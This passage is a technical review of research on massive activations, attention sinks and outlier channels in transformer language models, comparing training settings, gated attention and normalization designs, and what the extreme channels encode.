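In the last stage, a few channels separate from the rest. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-410M, the top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 per cent. The other large channels shrank one after another, and neither the size of their gradients nor their G predicted which would stay large. At step 16,000, zeroing any one of the final top three lowered the average attention to the first token by at most 0.015, while zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Qin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in finished models, which were barely affected until the last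 critical neuron was removed.

Training also seems to regulate the length of the token's vector more than the size of any one channel. In the 51-million-weight model, the researchers doubled the weights feeding the largest channel, and 300 more training steps removed 73 per cent of the extra length. When they spread the same extra length over the top 16 channels, training removed 71 per cent. This small model has many large channels of similar size, though, so the result may not hold for a fully trained model in which two or three channels are much larger than the rest.

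### Weight decay in a seven-billion-weight model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues had already varied the training settings at a much larger scale. They trained a seven-billion-weight Llama-type model once for each setting and measured perplexity, the largest activation, and the share of attention heads with a sink. They counted a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30 per cent of the head's attention on average.

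| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0.1, β₂ = 0.95) | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8 | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3 | 1,848 |
| Learning rate a quarter as high | 11.8 | 18.6 | 1,447 |
| Learning rate four times as high | 10.2 | 39.2 | 2,723 |
| Learning rate constant after warm-up | 10.7 | 56.8 | 2,870 |
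| β₂ = 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0 | 2,832 |
| β₂ = 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9 | 1,855 |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, to 12,275. This rules out a literal reading of the subtitle, in which decay drives the growth, but it fits the experiments in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. When the decay coefficient λ is zero, the balance between Adam and decay gives no finite peak, so 12,275 is probably the value the activation had reached when training stopped. A longer run without decay should produce a still larger value.

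The run with twice as much text also fits the idea that activations peak and then decline, since its largest activation was less than half the baseline's. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues report only the end of each run, so their results would not show a peak. It is also unclear how much text their baseline was trained on. The main text gives 100 billion tokens, but the listed settings, 5,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, come to only 10 billion.

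The two studies agree less well about the learning rate. In the 51-million-weight model, the falling learning rate made the median activation decline more steeply, which suggests that a constant rate should leave larger values. In the seven-billion-weight model, the constant rate left a smaller maximum activation, 2,870 compared with 3,818. The constant rate may have carried that model further through the same life cycle, because the learning rate multiplies weight decay as well as the gradient. The models also differ in size and normalization, and one study tracked the median while the other tracked the maximum.

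Random variation is another possible reason. The table shows one run per setting, and the life-cycle study found that the number of large channels and the layer where they first appear change with the seed. The gap between 3,818 and 2,832 for the two values of β₂ may therefore mean little. The result without weight decay, though, is far outside the range of the others.

Without weight decay, the activation was larger, but perplexity was slightly worse and fewer heads had a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to normalization, which hides further growth once the activation dominates its token's vector.

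### Gradients that collect at the first token

Neither Adam nor weight decay explains why the extreme values occur mostly at attention sinks. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass, when training computes the gradients.

An attention head's output for token t is yₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼvⱼ, the value vectors weighted by t's attention shares aₜⱼ. In the backward pass the same shares apply in reverse. If gₜ is the gradient at yₜ, the gradient at the value vector of token s is

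gradient at vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ · gₜ

with the sum running over token s and all later tokens. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half of their attention. If their gradients all point the same way, the first token receives 500 times one token's gradient. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total is about √(1,000 × 0.5²), or 16 times one token's gradient. Either way, the attention sink becomes what Chen, Lin and Yao call a gradient sink.

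The gradient at the first token's normalized input was typically 10 to 100 times larger than the average over the next 31 tokens. This held in models trained for the study and in four public ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Most of the excess came through the value vectors.

Before this gradient reaches the earlier blocks, it has to pass back through RMSNorm. Write RMSNorm as y = γ·x / rms(x), with rms(x) for the denominator and γ for the learned factors. Then

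|gradient at x| ≤ (largest γ / rms(x)) · |gradient at y|

The spike in the LLaMA2-7B example lowers this limit by a factor of 93. Chen, Lin and Yao found that, in both their own models and the public ones, gradients did shrink most at the tokens with the longest vectors. As a result, the gradient in the residual stream stayed about the same size from block to block.

This is still only a correlation, and the formula shows that a large activation damps the gradient without showing that the gradient makes the activation large. So they trained models in which something else did the damping. Their modification, V-scale, multiplies each value vector v by

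φ = |v|² / (|v|² + C)

where C is a number that each head learns. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors. If |v|² is a tenth of C, V-scale multiplies the part of the gradient at right angles to v by 0.09 and the part along v by 0.26. For long value vectors it changes almost nothing.

In a model with 300 million weights, V-scale lowered the median ratio of the first token's gradient to its neighbours' gradients from 40.3 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained, and the first token's vector became clearly shorter. A model with a billion weights gave similar results, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.83, compared with 22.84 for the ordinary version.

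V-scale also changes the forward pass, because it shortens the value vectors. Chen, Lin and Yao therefore trained a second 300-million-weight model in which the value vectors kept their full length and only the gradients shrank. The massive activations shrank about as much as they had with V-scale. This is the most convincing test of any proposed cause, because the altered model computes exactly the same output as an ordinary one with the same weights.

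Adam complicates this explanation because it divides each weight's gradient by its usual size, so a gradient that was always 40 times larger would not produce larger steps. Size could still matter because the gradient of a weight in an earlier block is a sum over all tokens, and an undamped first token could dominate that sum. Chen, Lin and Yao do not test this, and they list the optimizer among the influences they have not ruled out.

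The formula also doesn't set an upper limit. It gives a size at which damping is sufficient, but no reason for growth to stop there. Weight decay could provide that limit. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tested the formula by deleting large channels one at a time, and found that the gradient multiplied by rms(x) stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. But this was a mild test, because deleting the largest channel changed rms(x) by only about 5 per cent.

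One training run by Sun, Canziani and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that sinks cause massive activations through their gradients. They computed the loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, so the model was never trained to predict from short contexts. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 13 per cent, but the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470. If the gradient explanation is right, weaker sinks should have led to smaller activations. The explanation may still hold, because they measured sinks on 64-token texts, and the model may have strong sinks at the longer lengths it was trained on. Measuring its attention and gradients at those lengths would settle the matter.

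### Word frequency and BERT's outlier channels

The oldest of these explanations links BERT's outlier channels to token frequency. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) took tokens from a Wikipedia sample and compared how common each was in text like BERT's training data with the size of its values in channels 308 and 381, the two that Kovaleva and colleagues had identified. More common tokens had larger values there, and the correlation was much stronger than in random channels. It was strongest in the early layers for channel 308 and in the middle layers for channel 381. Tokens with large values in these channels also tended to receive more attention.

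To test whether token frequency is a cause, they trained three medium-sized BERT models from the same starting weights, changing only the text. The first text had a separator token after every sentence. The second had one separator per 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. The third kept a separator after every sentence but replaced many common words with random rare ones. The table gives each model's accuracy on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, before and after they removed the outlier channel whose loss damaged that model most.

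| Training text | Intact (%) | Channel removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| One separator per 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The model trained on flattened word frequencies depended least on its outliers, as the frequency explanation predicts. But its text was partly nonsense and its accuracy was lower from the start, so Puccetti and colleagues concede that the effect may be weaker because the model was weaker. With a rarer separator, removing the outlier did two and a half times as much damage, although the frequency explanation predicts that it should have done less. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one, while the first model had two.

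The first two models developed their worst outlier in the same channel, 378, but the third did not. The starting weights probably influence which channel this is, as the life-cycle study's results across seeds also suggest, and the training text can change it.

Models of other kinds of data give mixed support for the idea that word frequency causes outliers. Puccetti and colleagues found none in a model of proteins or a model of speech, and suggest this is because both have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they did find outliers in a vision transformer. Its accuracy on a test with 100 kinds of image fell from 92.5 to 84.9 per cent without its two outlier channels. That model has no vocabulary, so word frequency can't be the cause there.

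Token frequency explains even less about massive activations at the first token, where almost any token, including a rare word, produces a spike. It could still help explain why they also occur at full stops, line breaks and words like "and", which are among the most common tokens. Training a Llama-type model on text with most of its full stops removed would test this.

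## Models trained without extreme values

The removal experiments show what trained models depend on, but not whether a model has to develop extreme values, because a model with a different design might perform the same function without them. To test this, researchers have changed the design before training and compared how well the resulting models predict text.

### A key and a value that belong to no token

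Sun, Chen and colleagues had argued that spike tokens add a nearly constant term to the output of attention. If so, a model with such a term built in should not need a spike. They gave every attention head two extra learned vectors, a key k′ and a value v′, which are the same for every text. For a token with query q that can draw on t tokens, the head computes

(p₁, …, pₜ, p′) = softmax([q·k₁, …, q·kₜ, q·k′] / √d)

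output = p₁v₁ + … + pₜvₜ + p′v′

where d is the length of a key vector. The extra pair acts like one more token that every query can attend to, except that it has no row in the table of hidden states.

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three small GPT-2 models, each trained on about 2 billion tokens. One was ordinary, one had the extra key and value vectors, and one began every text with a learned sink token. All three did equally well on held-out web text. (The paper gives their perplexity as 3.04, but that is almost certainly the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21.) Only the model with the extra vectors had no massive activations, and most of its attention went to those vectors, even in the first layer. The sink token probably didn't prevent massive activations because it still passes through the residual stream, so each layer has to compute its key and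 value again.

Three simpler changes failed to remove the massive activations. One fixed k′ and v′ at zero. Another added a learned score for each pair of positions. The last added a learned constant v′ directly to the attention output, which should have worked if the network needed only a constant. In the successful formula, the key k′ and value v′ are constant but the share p′ depends on the query, so each token can take a different amount of v′.

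Sun, Chen and colleagues warned that they had tested the extra key and value only on a small GPT-2, and these explicit biases are not a general cure. The biases did not work when Owen and colleagues trained a Llama-type model with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Combining them with Target Variance Rescaling, which rescales the weights during training to control extreme values, was more successful. This fits the finding that a few abnormally large weights produce the spike.

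### Four ways to keep the peak low

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested other designs on a seven-billion-weight Llama-type model. They report training it on 100 billion tokens, though their listed settings imply only 10 billion. The table gives the main results, including the share of heads that have an attention sink.

| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
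| Baseline (RMSNorm before each block) | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| RMSNorm before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| RMSNorm after each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| Element-wise tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Gate computed from the current state, per channel | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Same gate, per head | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |
| Same gate, one per token | 10.2 | 31.2 | 316 |
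| Gate with fixed values, per channel | 10.1 | 42.2 | 1,922 |
| Gate computed from the position | 10.1 | 41.1 | 1,755 |
| Gate computed from the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1 | 1,966 |
| Attention blocks only, no feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9 | 637 |

Five designs, two of them versions of the same gate, cut the peak by a factor of seven or more without raising perplexity. Only the design with normalized queries and keys keeps the peak below 100, the first threshold for a massive activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't give the medians, so we can't check whether the other designs exceed the second threshold of 1,000 times the median.

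Normalizing after each block, an arrangement called sandwich normalization, limits what one block can add to the stream:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + RMSNorm(Fᵢ(RMSNorm(hᵢ)))

With 4,096 channels, no entry of a rescaled vector can exceed 64 before the learned factors apply, so a step-up block can no longer add thousands to one channel. The peak of 520 must come from at least nine blocks writing to the same channel, or from learned factors above 1.

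Those factors still allow large values to form. Google's Gemma 3 models also normalize each block's output, yet their activations overflow 16-bit arithmetic. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation that traced the overflow to this normalization, which produced excessively large values. Extra normalization thus makes a large jump harder but doesn't rule it out.

The variant with normalized queries and keys drops the RMSNorm before the attention block and rescales only the query and key vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that spikes exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But the change to the value vectors could explain the result equally well. They are now computed from the residual stream without rescaling, so a spike of several thousand would give its token an enormous value vector and disrupt every token that attends to it.

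The element-wise tanh, known as Dynamic Tanh, replaces RMSNorm with

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a learned number, and γ and β are a learned scale and bias for each channel. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and 1, so a value of 2,500 in a channel gives the block almost the same input as a value of 50. There is also no shared denominator, so a spike in one channel can't shrink the others and make the token's vector nearly constant.

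The gate works differently. An ordinary attention head can't easily do nothing, because softmax makes its attention shares sum to one. The head can only put most of its attention on a token whose value vector adds little, which is what a sink token provides. With a gate, the head's output becomes

output′ = output ⊙ σ(x·W)

where x is the current token's rescaled vector, W is a learned matrix, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When σ is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, and it no longer needs the sink.

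The control gates support this explanation. A gate with fixed values can't open for one token and close for the next. That gate and one that depended only on position both left the sinks almost as common as before. But these controls also halved the largest activation, which the explanation does not predict. Each design had only one training run, so part of that drop could be chance.

### Gates that can't close

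Qiu, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) had already compared more than 30 gated designs in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. The team later used such gates in its public models. For the comparison below, the researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model on 400 billion tokens. The model has 15 billion weights, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token. They report the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers, so their figure is not comparable with the peaks above.

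| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to the first token (%) | Largest activation, layer average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7 | 1,053 |
| On the attention output, per channel | 5.761 | 4.8 | 94 |
| On the attention output, per head | 5.792 | 7.3 | 98 |
| On the attention output, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1 | 286 |
| On the value vectors | 5.820 | 29.7 | 125 |
| On the attention output, same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4 | 471 |
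| On the attention output, never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1 | 892 |

The last row is the most direct test of the off switch. Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so it could at most halve a head's output, and the sink and the large activations returned almost completely.

This row also shows that a gated model's better predictions are not evidence that the spike is useless. The restricted gate gave nearly half of the full gate's improvement in perplexity while the large activations stayed. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's non-linearity, which lets the attention block compute a richer function. Because of this gain, a gated model may match or beat an ordinary one even if losing the spike hurts its predictions.

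### Sinks without spikes, and spikes without sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that their tanh model has a peak activation of only 153 but more sinks than the baseline. They found that it still uses the first token as a fixed reference point, without a spike. Other work suggests that there are several ways to do this. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to an interaction between a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block and the key weights. When they trained models lacking any one of these components, sinks still formed.

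Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied the size of the attention heads and the positions at which they computed the training loss.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (32 heads of size 128, positions 1 to 4,096) | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| 32 heads of size 32 | 10.5 | 27.9 | 829 |
| 32 heads of size 8 | 11.3 | 4.1 | 291 |
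| 512 heads of size 8 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 1,205 |
| 16 heads of size 256 | 10.1 | 52.1 | 3,429 |
| Loss at positions 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1 | 5,411 |
| Loss at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| Loss at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 42,365 |
| Loss at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 7,193 |
| Loss at positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 30,634 |

The size of a head is the number of entries in its key vectors. Sinks became rarer in small heads, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a short key vector leaves too little room to separate the sink's key from all the others. The model with 32 heads of size 8 also had much less total attention capacity, which alone could have reduced the sinks. The version with 512 heads of size 8 had the same total capacity as the baseline, and sinks were still rare. The spike shrank much less, to 1,205.

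The runs that left out early positions have the largest spikes and few sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks help a model predict from short contexts. Sink heads mostly attend to nearby tokens, and they put the attention that distant tokens would otherwise receive on the first token. The inference is reasonable, but they counted sinks on 64-token texts, so the low counts may not hold at the lengths these models trained on. That objection doesn't apply to the spikes, which were ten times the baseline's size in two of these runs while perplexity stayed at 10.1.

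The version of the study published at ICML 2026, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, concludes that spikes and sinks occur together largely because of the pre-norm design. A theory paper at the same conference, *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, proposes that the two together limit how much attention mixes the vectors of different tokens, since too much mixing would make the vectors alike. According to the theory, sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens by taking attention that would otherwise go to those tokens. Every ordinary token then draws heavily on the sink token and would mix with it instead, but the massive activation limits this mixing.

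The theory predicts that a model can do without the spike if something else stops the sink token's value vector from spreading. In one of the paper's experiments, removing that vector restored the sinks even with the massive activations completely suppressed. Two other results fit the prediction. In the Qwen team's table, a gate on the value vectors cut the large activations by a factor of eight and left 29.7 per cent of the attention on the first token. V-scale, the change by Chen, Lin and Yao that shortens value vectors, also fits. The paper also states that gating largely preserves the sinks, which is true of gates on the value vectors but not of gates on the attention output, where the first token's share fell to 4.8 per cent.

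### What the change costs

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested their models narrowly, measuring perplexity at one size with one run per design. They did not examine whether the models would stay stable over a longer training run or how they would do on difficult tasks. Experiments by the Qwen team cover some of this, with mixed results.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, also from that team, reports a much worse result for the tanh design. In a model with 2 billion weights trained on 120 billion tokens, replacing RMSNorm with tanh raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, and perplexity from about 7.1 to 9.2. The learning rate may explain the disagreement with Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who trained at 0.0003. The Qwen team's tanh model converged at 0.0005, the lowest rate tried, but diverged at higher rates, while the team's RMSNorm baseline ran at 0.0043. If the learning rate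 is the cause, tanh is harmless at low rates but prevents the faster training that RMSNorm permits.

The study also capped every value in the residual stream during training. An ordinary model diverged early with a cap of 100 or less, and converged to a loss 0.006 higher with a cap of 1,000. A model with gated attention tolerated a cap of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003. An ordinary model therefore seems to need large values to train stably, and gated attention removes most of that need.

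However, the gate lowered the peak only from 6,000 to 2,800, a much smaller drop than Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw. The remaining extreme values were mainly outlier features, which the study calls residual sinks. They can act through RMSNorm at every token, and a gate on attention doesn't replace that function.

The Qwen team tried two ways to replace it. One multiplies each channel by a learned factor before RMSNorm, so that an ordinary value can become an extreme one just for the normalization. The peak fell from 2,800 to 640, and one channel's factor grew to 7.19. The extreme value had partly moved from the activations into the weights. The other method, GatedNorm, adds a gate after RMSNorm:

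y = RMSNorm(x), y′ = y ⊙ σ(B·s(A·y))

Here A maps the vector to a short one (for example, 16 entries), s is the smooth function from the feed-forward block, and B maps the result back to full width. The peak fell to 430, and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951.

On a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion weights, GatedNorm raised the average score over 11 tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual skill from 52.71 to 54.79. The score on one mathematics test rose by 8.8 points, and without that test the average gain is about 1.4 points. The models with and without GatedNorm both had gated attention, so the comparison concerns outlier features and gives little evidence about massive activations.

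For massive activations, the better evidence comes from the longer runs in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Qiu and colleagues trained an ordinary and a gated model, each with 1.7 billion weights, on 3.5 trillion tokens. The gated model had far fewer sudden jumps in its loss and ended with a perplexity of 6.130, compared with 6.180 for the ordinary model. In training on a trillion tokens, the ordinary model diverged when they raised the learning rate from 0.0053 to 0.008, while the gated model's perplexity improved from 7.101 to 7.078. They suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic, but they did not test this separately from the gate's other effects.

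They also tested both models on longer texts than the models had trained on, using RULER, which measures how well a model uses information in long inputs. At 32,000 tokens, within the trained range, the gated model scored 79.77 and the ordinary one 79.50. They then adjusted the position encoding to extend the range to 128,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ordinary one 31.65. They hypothesize that the ordinary model did worse because the adjustment disturbs the attention sinks it relies on.

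There is some evidence on stability, and it favours the gated design. But the largest model in these experiments has 24.6 billion weights, and the models were tested on standard question sets straight after pre-training. It is unknown whether a model without spikes would do as well after the further training current systems receive, or on tasks that take hours.

### Released models of 2025 and 2026

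Some of these designs are already in public use. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* compares two of Alibaba's models. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has no gate on attention, channels 1806 and 1423 of the first token exceed 1,000. Channel 1423 is also large at most other tokens, so one channel is both a spike channel and an outlier feature, unlike in the LLaMA2 models. In Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, the maximum is only 38.5. Its channel 1572 is still larger than the others at every token, as expected if the gate leaves outlier features in place.

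OLMo-2-7B was the only one of 18 models in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations. It normalizes block outputs, queries and keys, much like the design that gave a peak of 92. Gemma 3 normalizes all of these too and still has huge values, so this normalization can't be the whole reason. Gemma 3 also applies RMSNorm to the input of each block, while OLMo-2 does not, so a spike in OLMo-2 would reach the value vectors at full size. This difference might help explain the result, but that is only a guess because the two families differ in many other ways.

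OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, give each head a learned number s, which competes with the real tokens for attention:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σᵢ exp(zᵢ))

where zⱼ is the score of token j before softmax. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on defences against malicious instructions, explains that the model discards the share that goes to s and does not rescale the rest. For example, if ten tokens score 0 and s is 4, about 85 per cent of the attention disappears, and the head's output shrinks to about 15 per cent of its normal size. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, uses the same device.

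Researchers disagree about whether this removes the spikes in gpt-oss. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that real tokens have neither attention sinks nor massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that s has no value vector, so it can't add a constant term to the output, and they hypothesize that the model still uses massive activations at the start-of-text marker to do so. The GPT-2 experiments by Sun, Chen and colleagues partly support them. Fixing k′ and v′ at zero is the same as fixing s at 0, which Evan Miller proposed in his 2023 essay "Attention Is Off By One", cited in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Fixing s at 0 did not remove the massive activations in GPT-2, although a learned s may do better. Chen, Tian and colleagues also found that the largest value in gpt-oss-20b jumps and then stays high.

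Part of the disagreement about sinks may come from how researchers measure them. Some layers of gpt-oss can attend only to a window of recent tokens. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) notes that once the first token has left the window, its share of attention in those layers is zero by design, so the zero isn't evidence that the sink has gone. The Qwen team averaged attention over all layers, so its figure would understate any sink in the layers without a window. Hidden states should not have this problem, because a spike stays in the residual stream whether or not a layer can attend to its token. However, the Qwen team may have left out the start-of-text marker, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues expect the spike to be. Running both sizes of gpt-oss with and without the marker, and recording the peak hidden-state value at each layer, would test whether the spike depends on the marker.

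## What information the extreme channels carry

Mean ablation suggests that models use massive activations as constants, which models with a different design can supply in other ways. But several research groups report extreme channels that vary with the topic of a text or indicate whether a film review is positive. A constant could not carry this information. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the groups define "extreme" differently.

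To compare the results, it helps to split a channel's value at a token into two parts:

value = c + δ

A channel's value is c + δ, where c is its average at tokens in comparable positions (all first tokens, for example) and δ is the departure from that average in a given text. Only δ can carry information about the text. A channel can be extreme because c is large, because δ is large, or both. Zero ablation removes both c and δ, while mean ablation removes only δ.

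### A label in a single channel

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, looked for a large δ. They counted a channel as an outlier if its variance across sentences was at least five times the average across channels. They fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC). They then classified each sentence using only the channel with the highest variance, by whether its value was above or below a threshold. They tried 201 thresholds around the channel's average and kept the one that worked best on the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five tasks and four training runs.

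| Model | Whole vector | One channel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 |

In GPT-2, one channel did nearly as well as the whole vector. Some models failed on particular tasks, which the averages do not show. Pythia-410M scored 91.4 per cent on QNLI with either the whole vector or a single channel, but on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, using a single channel cut its score from 71.9 to 47.7 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, the single channel of Pythia-70M scored 68.8 per cent. Always answering yes would score about 67 per cent, because about two thirds of the pairs do mean the same.

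Across all channels, accuracy correlated strongly with variance. Part of that correlation is built in. Suppose the two classes are equally common, their averages in a channel lie D apart, and the variance within each class is s². The total variance is then

s² + D²/4

Separating the classes widely is enough to give a channel high variance, so fine-tuning can turn a channel into an outlier by writing the label there. But GPT-2's three most extreme channels were the same before and after fine-tuning, so in that model fine-tuning seems to have written the label into channels that were already extreme. The channels with the highest variance also don't always carry the label best. In BERT, the channel with the highest variance lost more than a fifth of the accuracy on QNLI, while the fifth-highest lost about half a per cent.

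Rudman and colleagues show that the label can be recovered from one outlier channel. They conclude that the value in this channel drives the model's decision, but their test doesn't establish that, since other channels may hold the label too. Luo and colleagues' film-review classifier hardly needed the outlier channels, which is consistent with other channels holding the label, although their models had not been fine-tuned.

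### A push towards common words

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, selected for a large c instead. They had eight models predict the next token after each of 50,000 100-word passages from Wikipedia. A channel counted as an outlier if its median value over the passages was among the most extreme 1 per cent of all values in the layer. They concentrated on the last layer, because most of its outlier channels are not outliers in earlier layers.

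The last layer is easier to analyse because only one step follows it. The model multiplies its final vector h by the unembedding matrix U, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each possible next token w:

scoreᵥᵥ = Σⱼ Uᵥᵥⱼ · hⱼ

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Each score is a sum over channels, so it splits exactly into a part from the outlier channels and a part from the rest. The table gives the percentage of next tokens that each model predicted correctly.

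| Model | Outlier channels | Intact | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |

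Zeroing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. With only its 36 outlier channels kept, Pythia-12B predicted 195 different tokens instead of 7,504, and it predicted "the" most often, 15,272 times. With the outliers zeroed, it predicted 11,116 different tokens. The outlier channels therefore push the model towards a few very common words. Such predictions are sometimes correct, since "the" and "a" alone are the right answer 7.5 per cent of the time.

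Macocco and colleagues tested whether the push depends on the context by examining passages where Pythia-12B correctly or incorrectly predicted a less common word, such as "States". The outlier channels still raised the score of "the" by about 5, as much as in passages where the model predicted a common word. Adding 5 to a token's score multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148. The model still predicted "States" because the other 5,084 channels raised that word's score by even more. Macocco and colleagues describe the outlier channels as a constant term that the other channels have to counterbalance.

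On this account, the channels encode which English words are common and almost nothing about the current input, so they consist mostly of the constant part c, with little of the varying part δ. But δ is not zero, because in Pythia-12B the values of many outlier channels correlate with how common the predicted word is, which would be impossible if they were constant. The two findings are consistent if the channels vary only slightly around a large average. Macocco and colleagues set the channels to zero, which removes both the average and the variation. Replacing each channel with its average would show how much the variation alone matters.

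Three models don't follow this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the contributions of the outlier channels nearly cancel out, and zeroing those channels has little effect. StableLM-12B performs much worse without its outlier channels, but they don't favour common words.

Removing Llama-7B's super weight has the opposite effect, making stopwords more likely. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer of their models, so the two results concern different things. A super weight acts early and through many later blocks, while a last-layer channel adds directly to the token scores.

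### Channels that follow the topic

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, make the strongest claim for content. They argue that the extreme channels most researchers treat as artefacts are specialised by subject, and that people can interpret them and use them to control a model. Their main model is Gemma-2-2B-it, which has 2,304 channels. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, they used 50 questions to select channels and another 50 to measure the effects. Their score for channel j is

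sⱼ = average over layers and questions of |average over tokens of hⱼ|

For each subject they kept the 100 channels with the highest scores. To check the selection, they also zeroed every channel, one at a time, at every layer and token. Zeroing any one of twelve channels lowered Gemma's accuracy by at least 4 points, averaged over the subjects, while zeroing most channels had almost no effect. The scores, which require no ablation, picked out 89 per cent of the ten channels per subject that lowered accuracy most when zeroed.

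Roh and colleagues then averaged the values of particular channels over layers and listed the tokens where each channel was highest. The table shows these tokens for a question about cellular respiration.

| Channel | Start-of-text marker | High values at other tokens | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | 2,043.9 | "The" 325.6, "biology" 147.3, "Krebs" 138.1 | subject and topic |
| 1068 | below 54.8 | "the" 64.8, "is" 62.2, "to" 60.7 | function words |
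| 2106 | below 38.4 | "ATP" 43.1, "phosphorylation" 41.1 | biological terms |

Channels 334 and 2106 vary with the content of the text. For a question about lipids, channel 334 had high values at "lipids" and "hydrophobic", and channel 2106 had high values at "acids" and "fatty". For a mathematics question, channel 334 had high values at "mathematics" and "probability".

Channel 334 varies fairly little compared with its average, which is 115 over the biology questions. The topic words reach 120 to 150, but the channel's ten highest tokens in the lipids question also include "the" at 120.8 and "questions" at 118.0. GPT-4o-mini classed 84 per cent of the channel's top 100 tokens in the biology questions as biology terms. But it was instructed to prefer the subject's own category wherever a token was relevant to it, and Roh and colleagues don't give the natural baseline, the share of biology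 terms among all the tokens.

Some of the interpretations also depend on the sign of a channel's values. The selection score is the same for either sign, but the lists rank tokens from the most positive value down. Roh and colleagues interpret channel 1046 as a detector of numbers and symbols. In a question about the area of a triangle, its ten highest values run from 0.4 down to −6.3, and all its other values are more negative, so the listed tokens are the ones at which the channel is least active. The channel may still distinguish numbers from words, but it would do so by being near zero at numbers.

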